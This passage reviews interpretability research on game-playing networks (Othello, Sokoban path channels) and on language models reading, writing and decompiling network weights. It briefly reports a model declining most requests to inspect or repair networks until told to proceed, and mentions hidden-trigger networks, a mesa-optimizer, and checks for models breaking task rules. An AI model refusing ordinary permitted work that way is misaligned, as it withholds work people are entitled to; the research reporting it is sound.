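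Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign that the network doesn't always derive the legal moves from its internal representation of the board. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 onwards, the moves often appeared first, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. This remained true when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Yet editing the board representation still worked after move 30, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

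Singh and colleagues tested the local rules by fitting a decision tree to each hidden unit. The tree predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees achieved an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 units (45 per cent). When the researchers replaced such units with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the units instead, accuracy dropped sharply.

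They then tested whether the trees had correctly identified what particular units do. For each square, they chose a line of discs that makes a move there legal, found the units whose trees respond to that line, and set those units to zero. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different line made the move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of positions with the chosen line and 9.4 per cent of control positions.

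Over all squares, the average fall in probability was less than twice as large in the targeted positions (0.057) as in the controls (0.031). The abstract describes the targeted effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, but that holds only for the two strictest measures, and only when the 12 playable squares nearest the centre are left out. In more than 70 per cent of the targeted positions, the move kept over a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network must be able to detect that the move is legal.

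Zhang took a different approach with a network trained on a 6×6 board, training a substitute for the ordinary hidden units in each layer. Each substitute has 8,192 features, of which only about 25 are active at a time, and is meant to separate meanings that a single hidden unit may mix together. The substitutes barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 99.3 and 99.6 per cent. Decision trees matched 58.1 per cent of the features almost perfectly in layer 0, but only 1.8 per cent in layer 5. Zhang attributes many of the failures to a lack of suitable descriptions for the trees to use, which affected 13 to 20 per cent of features.

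Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like units in layers 5 and 6, while Zhang found the most rule-like features at the beginning of the network. The two studies examined different networks and counted different things, and Zhang's standard for a match was much stricter, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. But they do show that "half the units follow rules" isn't a general fact about Othello networks.

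The evidence also conflicts less than it seems to. A unit that responds when one square is empty, the next is "yours" and the one beyond is "mine" follows a local rule, but it takes the board as its input. The later layers contain many such units, as one would expect if the network computes a board and then checks it for legal moves. The real disagreement is about the earlier layers, where Lin and colleagues' A4 rule belongs. Singh and colleagues' trees could explain fewer units there, and they cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't fit local rules.

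*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that the network has an internal model of the board, but that this model only partly explains its predictions, which also rely on brittle rules of thumb. This view fits the experiments best, because the edits show that the represented board affects the predictions, and the late-game results show that not every prediction depends on a completed board. Nobody has identified a single compact algorithm for computing ownership or rebuilt the whole network from local rules.

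### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The game has no opponent, so the research on it includes no reverse-engineering of an opponent model. That research does include the fullest published account of how a trained game-playing network's weights carry out an algorithm.

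Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give that account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a study of a recurrent network called DRC(3,3). The network learned through reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes in a 10×10 grid. It lost 0.1 points per step, gained 1 for each box placed on a target, lost 1 for removing one, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Nobody programmed it to plan or gave it a model of how boxes move.

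Researchers had suspected for years that the network plans anyway, and Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the earlier evidence. Guez and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2019, showed the network the opening position ten times before letting it move, and it solved 4.7 per cent more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the 2024 paper discussed above, found that the network often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. Bush and colleagues (2025) used logistic regression probes to decode the network's future moves, and changed its behaviour by editing its activations along the probes' directions. They suggested that it searches from the boxes and the targets at once.

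Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the level. In a "path channel" for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right from that square. Other channels do the same for other directions and for the player's own movements. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

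The researchers checked these labels by changing the channels in ways that should make the network choose a different move, then counting how often it did. The tests covered 10,000 steps of play.

| What they changed | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
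| Player-path channels | 53.2% |
| Box path, using a probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Player path, using a probe's direction | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels sit just before the output. The box-path result is more informative, because it shows that changing a plan changes the action. The box-path channels' advantage over the probe is within the margins of error, but the player-path channels clearly did better than the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues say the player-path scores are lower because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

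They also erased the values each channel carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and performance fell by 41.3 per cent. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels, though the others contribute too.

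### How the weights build a plan

The channels interact through kernels, which are small tables of weights. A 3×3 kernel determines how much a channel's value on one square depends on another channel's values on that square and its eight neighbours. The Sokoban network applies the same kernel at every square, which makes its weights much easier to read than Othello-GPT's. Othello-GPT has no such sharing built in, so it may need a separate rule for every part of the board.

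The picture reaches the first channels through two layers of weights, E₁ and E₂, with no non-linear step between them, and then through a third set, W. Many different pairs of E₁ and E₂ would have the same effect, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined the product W·E₂·E₁ instead of the separate weights. This product forms 9×9 kernels that start short path segments next to the player, the boxes and the targets.

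Other kernels extend those segments. In a channel for pushing right, one kernel copies activation from each square to the next square on the right, which continues a path forwards from a box. Another copies it to the left, which builds a path backwards from a target. Turn kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a path can go right and then down. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. These patterns are clearest in averages over many kernels. In individual kernels, the pattern is often shifted or has an extra square or two.

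Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the same extension kernels carry those values back along the path and erase it. In one level, a path from the target ran into a wall, negative values travelled back to the last junction, and the network built a different route from there. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In cases drawn from 512 levels, the same change stopped a neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent of the time in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions.

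The network chooses between competing routes for a box through a "winner-takes-all" mechanism. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a small initial advantage soon eliminates the weaker route. In a level with two equally good routes, setting the weights between the two routes' channels to zero left both plans active. In saved copies of the network, this pattern of weights appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

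To turn the plan into a move, other kernels copy the box's path into the player's path, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. The network then picks out the direction at the player's current square and sends it to the output.

### Rewards and the preference for short routes

Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored penalty for longer paths in the network's path channels, although the training reward penalised every step. Plans grow by a limited number of squares at a time, so a shorter route usually connects a box to its target first and suppresses the others.

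They tested this by starting the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares left to fill in, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three left and the shorter had two. Its choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route reached the target, not on the route's total length.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search, and say its path channels resemble a value function. Their experiments support the claim about search well. The comparison with a value function is looser, because they say the activations don't represent discounted reward or the penalty for each step.

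### A weight change that solved larger levels

If the account is right, it should help us repair the network when it fails. The original network solves some levels larger than those it trained on, but its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. It solved a winding level at sizes up to 15×15 and failed at larger ones.

A simplified calculation shows why stronger kernels might help. Suppose each square passes 80 per cent of its activation to the next, and a path is usable while its activation is above 0.1. The path then reaches 10 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 per cent, and the path reaches 56 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the share to 112 per cent, so the activation grows at every step and an error would spread as easily as a good plan.

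The real network behaved similarly. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the winding level at sizes up to 25×25 and a different level up to 40×40. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while other activations change chaotically.

The researchers also tried scaling only the path channels' kernels, the edit their account most directly suggests, but this didn't work as well. For the larger levels, they also had to replace the network's normal output layer, which accepts only 10×10 grids. They used a small probe that predicts the next action and matches the original layer 77.9 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore supports the idea that fading plans cause the failures, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the proposed mechanism.

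### What the account leaves out, and what it cost

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and their labels for the others are approximate. They used the level's contents and the network's future moves to predict each channel's values. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 66.4 per cent for box-path channels, 50.8 per cent for player-path channels and 48.0 per cent for channels that combine several directions. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions explain roughly 44, 26 and 23 per cent of the variation. The researchers consider the correlations lower bounds, because a simple regression can't capture plans that the network represented and then dropped.

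Their description also leaves out the network's cell state, a second memory alongside the channels. Replacing it with its average value lowered performance by 21 per cent, so it matters in some Sokoban levels. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

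The full analysis covers one trained network. The researchers looked for its main features in four others using an automatic method that labels channels by how well they predict future moves. All four had extension kernels and about as many path channels as the original, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. On the original network, the method's labels for the box and player channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (F1 score of 73.7 per cent).

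To label the channels manually, someone had to inspect all 96 and correct for the many that store information a square or two away from the place it refers to. The paper doesn't report how many hours this took. The labeling also built on years of earlier work that had established that the network plans and roughly what its plans contain. Taufeeque and colleagues believe theirs is the most detailed description of any network this complex, and they contrast it with narrower findings such as the evidence of look-ahead in the chess network Leela.

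## Giving the weights to a language model

To explain the Sokoban network, people inspected 96 channels by hand and drew on years of earlier research. It is much quicker to paste a network's weights into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model what the network does. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported doing this in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post dated 2 November 2026. Other researchers published replications and criticisms within days, mostly as preprints, blog posts and working notes with only a few runs per test.

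### Four games out of four

Takehi and colleagues took four small networks trained with PPO to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10×10 grid. They printed each network's weights as text, one line per input, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network played. Astra had no tools, couldn't run the network, and had no list of games to choose from. It named the game in all four cases, according to Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026).

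Kundu also notes that the post gives no grading rules and reports no controls. However, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute describe their test with shuffled weights as a copy of one in the original, so the two accounts disagree about the controls. The score of four out of four also seems to count a near miss as correct, since Goworek and colleagues mention that Astra had labelled the Freeway network "Frogger", a different game about crossing a road.

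Goworek and colleagues showed the same four networks three times each to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Each model was right all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they hadn't been guessing from the prompt or from the number and typical size of the weights. But shuffling also destroys all the other information a model could use, from a rough picture of the board to the whole policy, so this control can't show which information they used.

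Other models did less well. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, whose own weights are public, named 11 of 12 correctly. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, named 6 of 12, and 2 of 12 after the weights were shuffled. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B was right in 50 of 132 attempts on intact weights and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, so it could have scored nearly full marks on a test that used only the Freeway network.

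Nobody outside the companies knows where the ability came from. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably learned it from people's earlier experiments. Goworek and colleagues also suspect it came from later training rather than a new underlying model. Their indirect evidence is that Astra divides text into the same number of pieces as its predecessors, which a new underlying model often changes.

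### A picture in the first layer

The inputs to these game networks form several 10×10 grids, called channels. One channel marks the agent's position, and others mark moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that the prompt told Astra what each channel represents. Five channels make 500 inputs, and each input feeds 32 hidden units, so the first layer holds 16,000 of the roughly 17,000 weights. Each weight in that layer belongs to a known square and kind of object.

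Sean Goedecke showed in a blog post that a few lines of code can turn this layer into a picture. For each input i, the code calculates the overall size of the weights leaving it,

nᵢ = √(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²),

and colours the corresponding square accordingly. Goworek and colleagues drew these heatmaps for all four games. In the agent channel, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom and Pong's as a column. Pac-Man's map shows the corridors of a maze, and Freeway's shows a vertical band where the chicken crosses.

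The picture comes from the way gradient training works. The gradient for a first-layer weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = xᵢδⱼ,

where L is the loss, xᵢ is the value of the input, and δⱼ is how much the loss would change if the sum entering unit j changed. If nothing ever appears on a square, xᵢ is zero in every training position, and so is the gradient. The weights from that square keep their small starting values. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so 90 squares of the agent channel are always empty, and training never changes the 2,880 weights that leave them.

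A heatmap is therefore largely a record of where objects appeared during training. The unchanged weights multiply zeros in every position the game can reach, so replacing them with large random numbers would make the picture much harder to recognise without changing any of the network's moves. A network that chose its moves badly but met objects on the same squares would have the same blank areas. The sizes of the other weights also depend on what the network learned, but a reader can recognise a maze without that information. Like the payoff totals in Metzler's networks, the blank squares are information that training left in the weights but that doesn't affect play.

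### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, with the same grid and channels, to find out whether Astra could recover more than the layout. One game was Whac-A-Mole, and they designed the other two themselves. They asked Astra about each network three times, using the same prompt as before.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An asteroid falls towards a moving spaceship and dodges its bullets | The target on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
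| Moles appear in nine holes, and the "no-op" action hits them | The nine holes, that some hold something dangerous, and the game's name | That "no-op" hits a mole |
| A shooter moves along the middle row and fires up or down at targets | The layout, and in one reply that "up" and "down" fire | The firing, in two replies, and that missed shots wrap around the screen, in all three |

Astra's description of an earlier Whac-A-Mole network is good evidence that Astra was reading the layout from the weights. That network had trained for only ten million steps, compared with a billion for the final one, and ignored three of the holes. Astra mistook the game for a treasure hunt and described only the other six holes.

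Astra mostly failed to work out what the actions do. It described the player in Whac-A-Mole as collecting moles by stepping on them, and treated the hitting action as one the network avoids. It called the asteroid game "Frogger" in all three replies, even though the accompanying description was almost exact. The heatmaps also leave out what the actions do, showing where the holes are but not that "no-op" hits a mole.

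Combining the layout with other weights can reveal an action's effect, but Astra did this in only one of three attempts on the shooter network. In that attempt, it reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, because they have strong, specialised weights although the agent never leaves its row. It concluded, with 64 per cent confidence, that they fire at targets above and below.

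These tests also don't require a full description of the policy, so two networks that play the same game in opposite ways can correctly be given the same name. Exact scoring on repeated games avoids this problem.

### Atari networks without a board

Kundu removed the spatial layout by training networks on the Atari console's 128 bytes of working memory instead of a grid. One byte might store the ball's horizontal position and another the player's. Every network also has the same 18 actions, so the shape of the weights doesn't reveal the game. Each network has 13,586 weights.

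Kundu wrote the grading rules before calling Claude Opus 5.5. A game counted as recognised if the model named it in at least three of five attempts and gave that name in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other networks. The second condition prevents a model from passing by always giving the same answer. Kundu also tested copies of the networks with the hidden units in a different order.

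| Game | Correct | Correct, hidden units reordered | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.84 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.17 |

The total is 14 of 20, compared with about five expected from guessing among the four games. Opus 5.5 also described both untrained networks as untrained.

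For Freeway, the main clue was in the output layer, where every action that includes "up" has a positive bias. This is evidence about the policy, since the chicken has to go up to cross the road. For Pong and Breakout, the model first found the bytes with unusually large weights. Kundu confirmed these by calculating the overall size of each byte's weights, which the prompt didn't include. The model then matched the bytes to memory maps it had learned in training. In Breakout, for example, bytes 99 and 101 hold the ball's position, as a published annotation of the console's memory confirms.

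The language model identified from the weights which inputs mattered, then relied on memory to interpret them. For Ms. Pac-Man, it identified the bytes with large weights but could not recall a map that matched them, and its guesses for the game included Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. It would have the same problem with a new, undocumented game.

The reordered copies don't add much evidence. Reordering the hidden units moves the numbers within each line of text, but each byte's weights keep the same overall size, so a reader looking for the inputs with the largest weights would find the same ones. Kundu also calls this control close to trivial for the model.

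### When the shape gives the answer

Kundu's next experiment shows how much a language model can infer from a network's dimensions alone. The networks had learned four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would make them easy to identify, so Kundu added inputs that are always zero and extra actions that repeat existing ones. The prompt did not mention this padding.

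The first version gave every network eight inputs and four actions. Kundu acknowledges that this was a mistake, because LunarLander also has eight inputs and four actions. A second version used ten inputs and five actions.

| Task | Its own inputs and actions | Correct with 8 inputs, 4 actions | Correct with 10 inputs, 5 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 4, 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Acrobot | 6, 3 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
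| MountainCar | 2, 3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| LunarLander | 8, 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Opus 5.5's score on LunarLander fell from five to zero when the shape changed, so its perfect score in the first version wasn't evidence that it had read the policy. Including the copies with reordered units, it answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts in the first version. In the second, it named a multi-agent task with ten inputs and five actions in 21 of 28 attempts.

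The model sometimes found evidence against its answer and explained it away. In the first version, CartPole's four actions were two pairs of duplicates, so the outputs for each pair were nearly equal. The model noted this every time but interpreted the pairs as the spacecraft's two side engines. Its confidence in wrong answers averaged about 0.82, no lower than its confidence in right ones.

In the second version, the seven replies that mentioned padding or unused inputs were all correct, and the other 21 were all wrong. One correct Acrobot reply used the same fact that produces the heatmaps. An input that is always zero receives no gradient, so its weights keep their starting pattern, in which the weights from different inputs are at right angles to one another. The reply used this to count six inputs whose weights had changed in training, which is the number Acrobot uses.

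These seven replies show that the weights contained enough information to identify at least some of the tasks. Telling the model about the padding might still not have corrected the other 21. The correct replies were also much longer, at 5,600 to 28,800 tokens compared with about 2,000 for the replies that named the multi-agent task, and the longer reasoning may have helped in other ways.

### Real structure with a familiar name

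Ahmed found a similar pattern in networks that classify images. These had about 125,000 weights, and Opus 5.5 again worked without tools. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with four classes of vehicles and six of animals. Its output weights separate the two groups clearly. Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 found that these four belong together, but gave them the animal names that the standard numbering has at those positions. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

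Another network classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. The language model described the network's six outputs as animals from CIFAR-10. It correctly linked a feature for dark green to one output, but called that output "frog" instead of "trees".

Ahmed ran most tests only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. But Kundu's other experiments support the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 examined small networks that generate pictures of a single shape, and in all seven attempts on the circle network it described handwritten digits. In another test, it could use code to analyse the weights of three small language models, but not to run the models. In all 15 attempts, it identified the attention head that copies repeated text. It also answered "English" all 15 times when Kundu asked which language the model was trained on, although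 only one of the three models had learned English.

For game networks, renumbering the actions would be a useful equivalent of Ahmed's test. A reader who has worked out what "up" does from the weights should still identify it at its new position, while one who relies on the usual order would get it wrong.

### Networks written by a language model

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network's weights from scratch, as Garrido Merchán did with Claude. Astra received the rules and source code of Breakout and had to produce a working player in one reply without tools. That network scored 517. In three further attempts by Goworek and colleagues, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

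To check that Astra wasn't recalling a network from its training data, the researchers asked it for players for two altered versions of Breakout, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. These players averaged 515 on the versions they were written for, while a network that Astra had written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0.0 on the upside-down one.

A PPO network of the same size had scored only 25 after 500 million training steps, but Goworek and colleagues suspect its training settings were poor. They cite a tuned version of PPO that reached about 679 on the same game, though possibly with a different scoring method.

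The written networks look nothing like the trained one:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size of those weights | Largest weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

In Astra's network, only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first hidden layer do anything. Two of those units track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights are so large that its units act as on/off switches. The network ignores the bricks.

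Goworek and colleagues tested this account by having language models translate the network back into a program. They gave the weights separately to Opus 5.5 and Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. The instructions allowed both models to analyse the weights with Python, but not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and averaged the same score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

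Even when told nothing about the game, both models produced programs that matched the network in every board situation. Programs decompiled from three weaker written networks also matched those networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. Only the instructions prevented the models from running the network, but Goworek and colleagues report that another agent later checked and found no breach.

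That is far more than Astra recovered from the trained networks, but language models had written every network in the decompilation tests. Each network started as a strategy that fits into a few rules, and it used separate units for separate steps. Andreas Maier criticised the MIT post on similar grounds, arguing that writing a network amounts to compiling a hand-designed program. Language models could write good Breakout programs before they could write good networks, which supports his argument. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored 31. Astra's program scored 696 and its networks averaged 457.

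The written networks did much worse when the task had no obvious program to compile. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6 per cent of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and ordinary training gives 96.7 per cent. A trained network may also have no neat program for a reader to recover, so success on written networks is weak evidence of how well a model could decompile trained ones.

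### How large a network a model can read

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the effect of size more systematically, using medical prediction networks instead of game players. They simulated patients and planted one extra relationship in the data, such as a risk of death that rose once a laboratory value passed 6, or only when two values were both high. They trained networks of different sizes on this data and asked Astra to write a simple formula that reproduced each network's predictions. A relationship counted as recovered if it had the right direction in the formula and was at least half as strong as in the network.

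| Weights | Tools | Recovered | Strength in the formula, relative to the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 353 | none | 12 of 12 | 0.56 to 1.07 |
| 1,217 | none | 5 of 6 | 0.44 to 1.69 |
| 3,457 | none | 4 of 6 | 0.00 to 2.39 |
| 38,401 | calculator | 12 of 12 | 0.97 to 1.08 |

Without tools, Astra read the 353-weight networks reliably, but at 3,457 weights its estimates ranged from no effect to more than twice the true effect. In the failed replies, it wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it measured how the prediction changed around one typical patient and extended that change as a straight line. A straight line can't represent an effect that depends on two values together, and at 3,457 weights Astra found this kind of relationship in only one of three runs.

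On small networks, Astra does seem to have read the function from the weights. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, reordered their hidden units and reversed the signs of half of those units, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Astra recovered the same relationships as before, at almost the same strengths.

In Oksanen's *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Astra and Claude Fable described how a trained steering network with 253 weights responds, and the control laws they stated matched the measured values. The prompts had told them what the inputs and outputs meant and how the tractor moves. Despite understanding the network, Fable only occasionally managed to fix it without simulated feedback.

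The difference between the tasks could explain why language models could name the game from networks of about 17,000 weights, but reached a limit somewhere around a thousand weights when writing formulas for a network's predictions. To name a game, a model only has to recognise where the large first-layer weights are, and it can examine each input separately. To write a formula, it has to combine the effects of many hidden units, which takes more work as the network grows. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the size of the game networks.

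The wording of the request also affects whether the model attempts the task. When Liu and Yang asked Astra to find suspicious patterns in a network or repair the network, Astra declined 17 of 21 times, often because the prompt hadn't defined what counted as suspicious. After they added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. A refusal in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

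### Reading weights or calculating with them

Matthew Honnibal objected in a blog post that "natively reading weights" covers very different activities in the MIT experiments. Only three of the eight experiments relied on the printed numbers alone. Others let the model write code, and some let it run the network. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who found Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" directions, described the results as a model doing old-school interpretability research rather than "anything spooky".

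*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested a condition between these extremes, in which language models could analyse the weights with numerical tools but could not run the network. On ten reading tasks, which included identifying what a small network had learned to do, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1, Opus 5.5 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.470. Each model had only one or two attempts per task. Attempts that an automatic check flagged for possible rule-breaking scored zero until a person could review them, so the true scores may be higher.

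Liu and Yang's calculator made an even larger difference. With it, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, whatever their size. In some of those runs, the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions for inputs that Astra chose, and the results were just as good. For these networks, Astra needed to be able to calculate and experiment, but seeing the weights had no measurable benefit.

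That finding may not extend to networks with hidden triggers, which Liu and Yang didn't test. The planted relationships affected predictions over a wide range of inputs, so a modest number of queries could reveal them. A player that defects only after ten cooperations in a row is much harder to expose by querying, but its weights might reveal the trigger.

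## Recovering exact strategies for repeated games from weights

Recovering a strategy for a repeated game is a stricter test of a language model than naming a game, because a computer can compare the proposed strategy with the network on every history up to a chosen length. In a single-author study, Crayton ran this test in November 2026 on DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model. The language model worked from printed weights, without tools or feedback, and gave one reply to each question.

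### Networks that implement a known machine

These are the recurrent networks with 32 ReLU hidden units described earlier. Of their 1,218 weights, 1,024 connect hidden units to each other, 96 come from the three inputs (two for the opponent's last action and one for the first round), 64 go to the scores for the two actions, and 34 are biases.

Crayton started with finite-state machines and used three methods to make networks that implement them. A compiler wrote the first group directly from the machines. The second group consists of copies of the first, with the hidden units reordered and rescaled and extra units added to hide the compiler's design. Crayton trained the third group by gradient descent to imitate a machine's play. Crayton dropped any network that differed from its machine on any opponent sequence up to a set length.

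In a compiled network, a machine with n states uses 2n + 1 of the hidden units. The paper doesn't give the compiler's formulas, but one design with this count has a unit for the first round and a unit for every pairing of a state with an opponent's move. For grim, which has two states, it looks like this:

| Unit | Switches on when | Adds to the score for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u₀ | it is the first round | cooperate |
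| u₁C | grim was in state 1 and the opponent cooperated | cooperate |
| u₁D | grim was in state 1 and the opponent defected | defect |
| u₂C | grim was in state 2 and the opponent cooperated | defect |
| u₂D | grim was in state 2 and the opponent defected | defect |

Each of the five units is an "and" gate of the kind Garrido Merchán used. For example, u₁D = max(0, u₀ + u₁C + d − 1), where u₀ and u₁C are values from the previous round and d is 1 if the opponent has just defected. Exactly one of the five is on in any round. The other 27 units do nothing.

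### Scoring against the best possible play

Two of Crayton's four tasks, writing and repairing a policy, need a standard of good play. Each instance has a payoff table with values between 0 and 1, a list of opponent types with their probabilities, and a continuation probability δ of 0.9. The opponents include tit-for-tat, grim, Pavlov, five other familiar strategies and some randomly generated machines. The player is never told which type it is facing.

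As explained earlier, an optimal player only has to track the types it hasn't ruled out and their current states. Call this information b. The best achievable value from there satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | b) · [(1 − δ) A[a, o] + δ V(b′)],

where a is the player's action, o is the opponent's, A is the payoff and b′ is what the player knows afterwards. Value iteration starts from a guess for every V(b) and applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle.

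The earlier example of an opponent who is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or an unconditional defector needs only four values:

| What the player knows | Value | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent is tit-for-tat and about to cooperate | 3.000 | cooperate |
| Opponent is tit-for-tat and about to defect | 2.700 | cooperate |
| Opponent is the defector | 1.000 | defect |
| Nothing yet | 1.965 | defect |

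Crayton measures how far a policy falls short by

ρ = (V* − V) / (V* − V_const),

where V* is the optimum and V_const is the value of the better constant policy. An optimal policy has ρ = 0, and a policy no better than always making the same move has ρ = 1. In the example, always cooperating is worth 1.5, so tit-for-tat's ρ is 0.015/0.465, or about 0.03. It would still count as a failure, because success requires a gap of at most 10⁻⁹.

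### Writing an optimal policy

In the writing task, the language model received the payoffs, a description of the opponents in English, and the network's layout. It had to produce an optimal policy for each of 20 instances, in three formats:

| Format | Optimal, all instances | Optimal where no familiar strategy is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State machine, which Crayton's program compiles | 20 of 20 | 17 of 17 |
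| List of the non-zero weights | 18 of 20 | 15 of 17 |
| Every weight in full | 13 of 20 | 10 of 17 |

The results in the right-hand column rule out simple recall of textbook strategies. An evolutionary search over the weights never reached the optimum, even with 10,000 exact evaluations per instance, and its median ρ was 0.83.

The language model could therefore work out the best policy every time, but it got some answers wrong when it had to write out more numbers. Crayton cautions that the sample is too small to distinguish the formats, which is true of the comparison of 20 against 18. But the model solved seven instances when it answered as a machine that it failed when it answered in full, and none the other way round. A split this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

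*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that a language model first finds a symbolic solution and then translates it into weights, which would explain this pattern. In the 21 written networks that the paper rebuilt from an earlier study, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero. Success at writing networks also extends beyond DeepSeek and repeated games. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), two language models wrote policy networks for three environments, and an exact checker found all 18 networks optimal.

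### Predicting moves and recovering the machine

Crayton tested a language model's reading of the networks in two ways. In the first task, the model had to give a network's move after the empty history and after every sequence of one to three opponent moves, fifteen histories in all. It got all fifteen right in 34 of 36 replies. The two failures were on the same disguised network, and in both the model gave the right moves shifted by one position.

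These replies covered twelve networks, with three replies for each. Six networks played familiar strategies, four implemented random machines and two had shuffled weights. The language model was right in every reply about the shuffled networks, whose moves it could not have recalled from any known strategy. However, a shuffled network might make the same move after every history, and the paper doesn't say whether these did. The random machines are better evidence. For them, the model got all fifteen moves right in ten of twelve replies, and the other two were the shifted replies.

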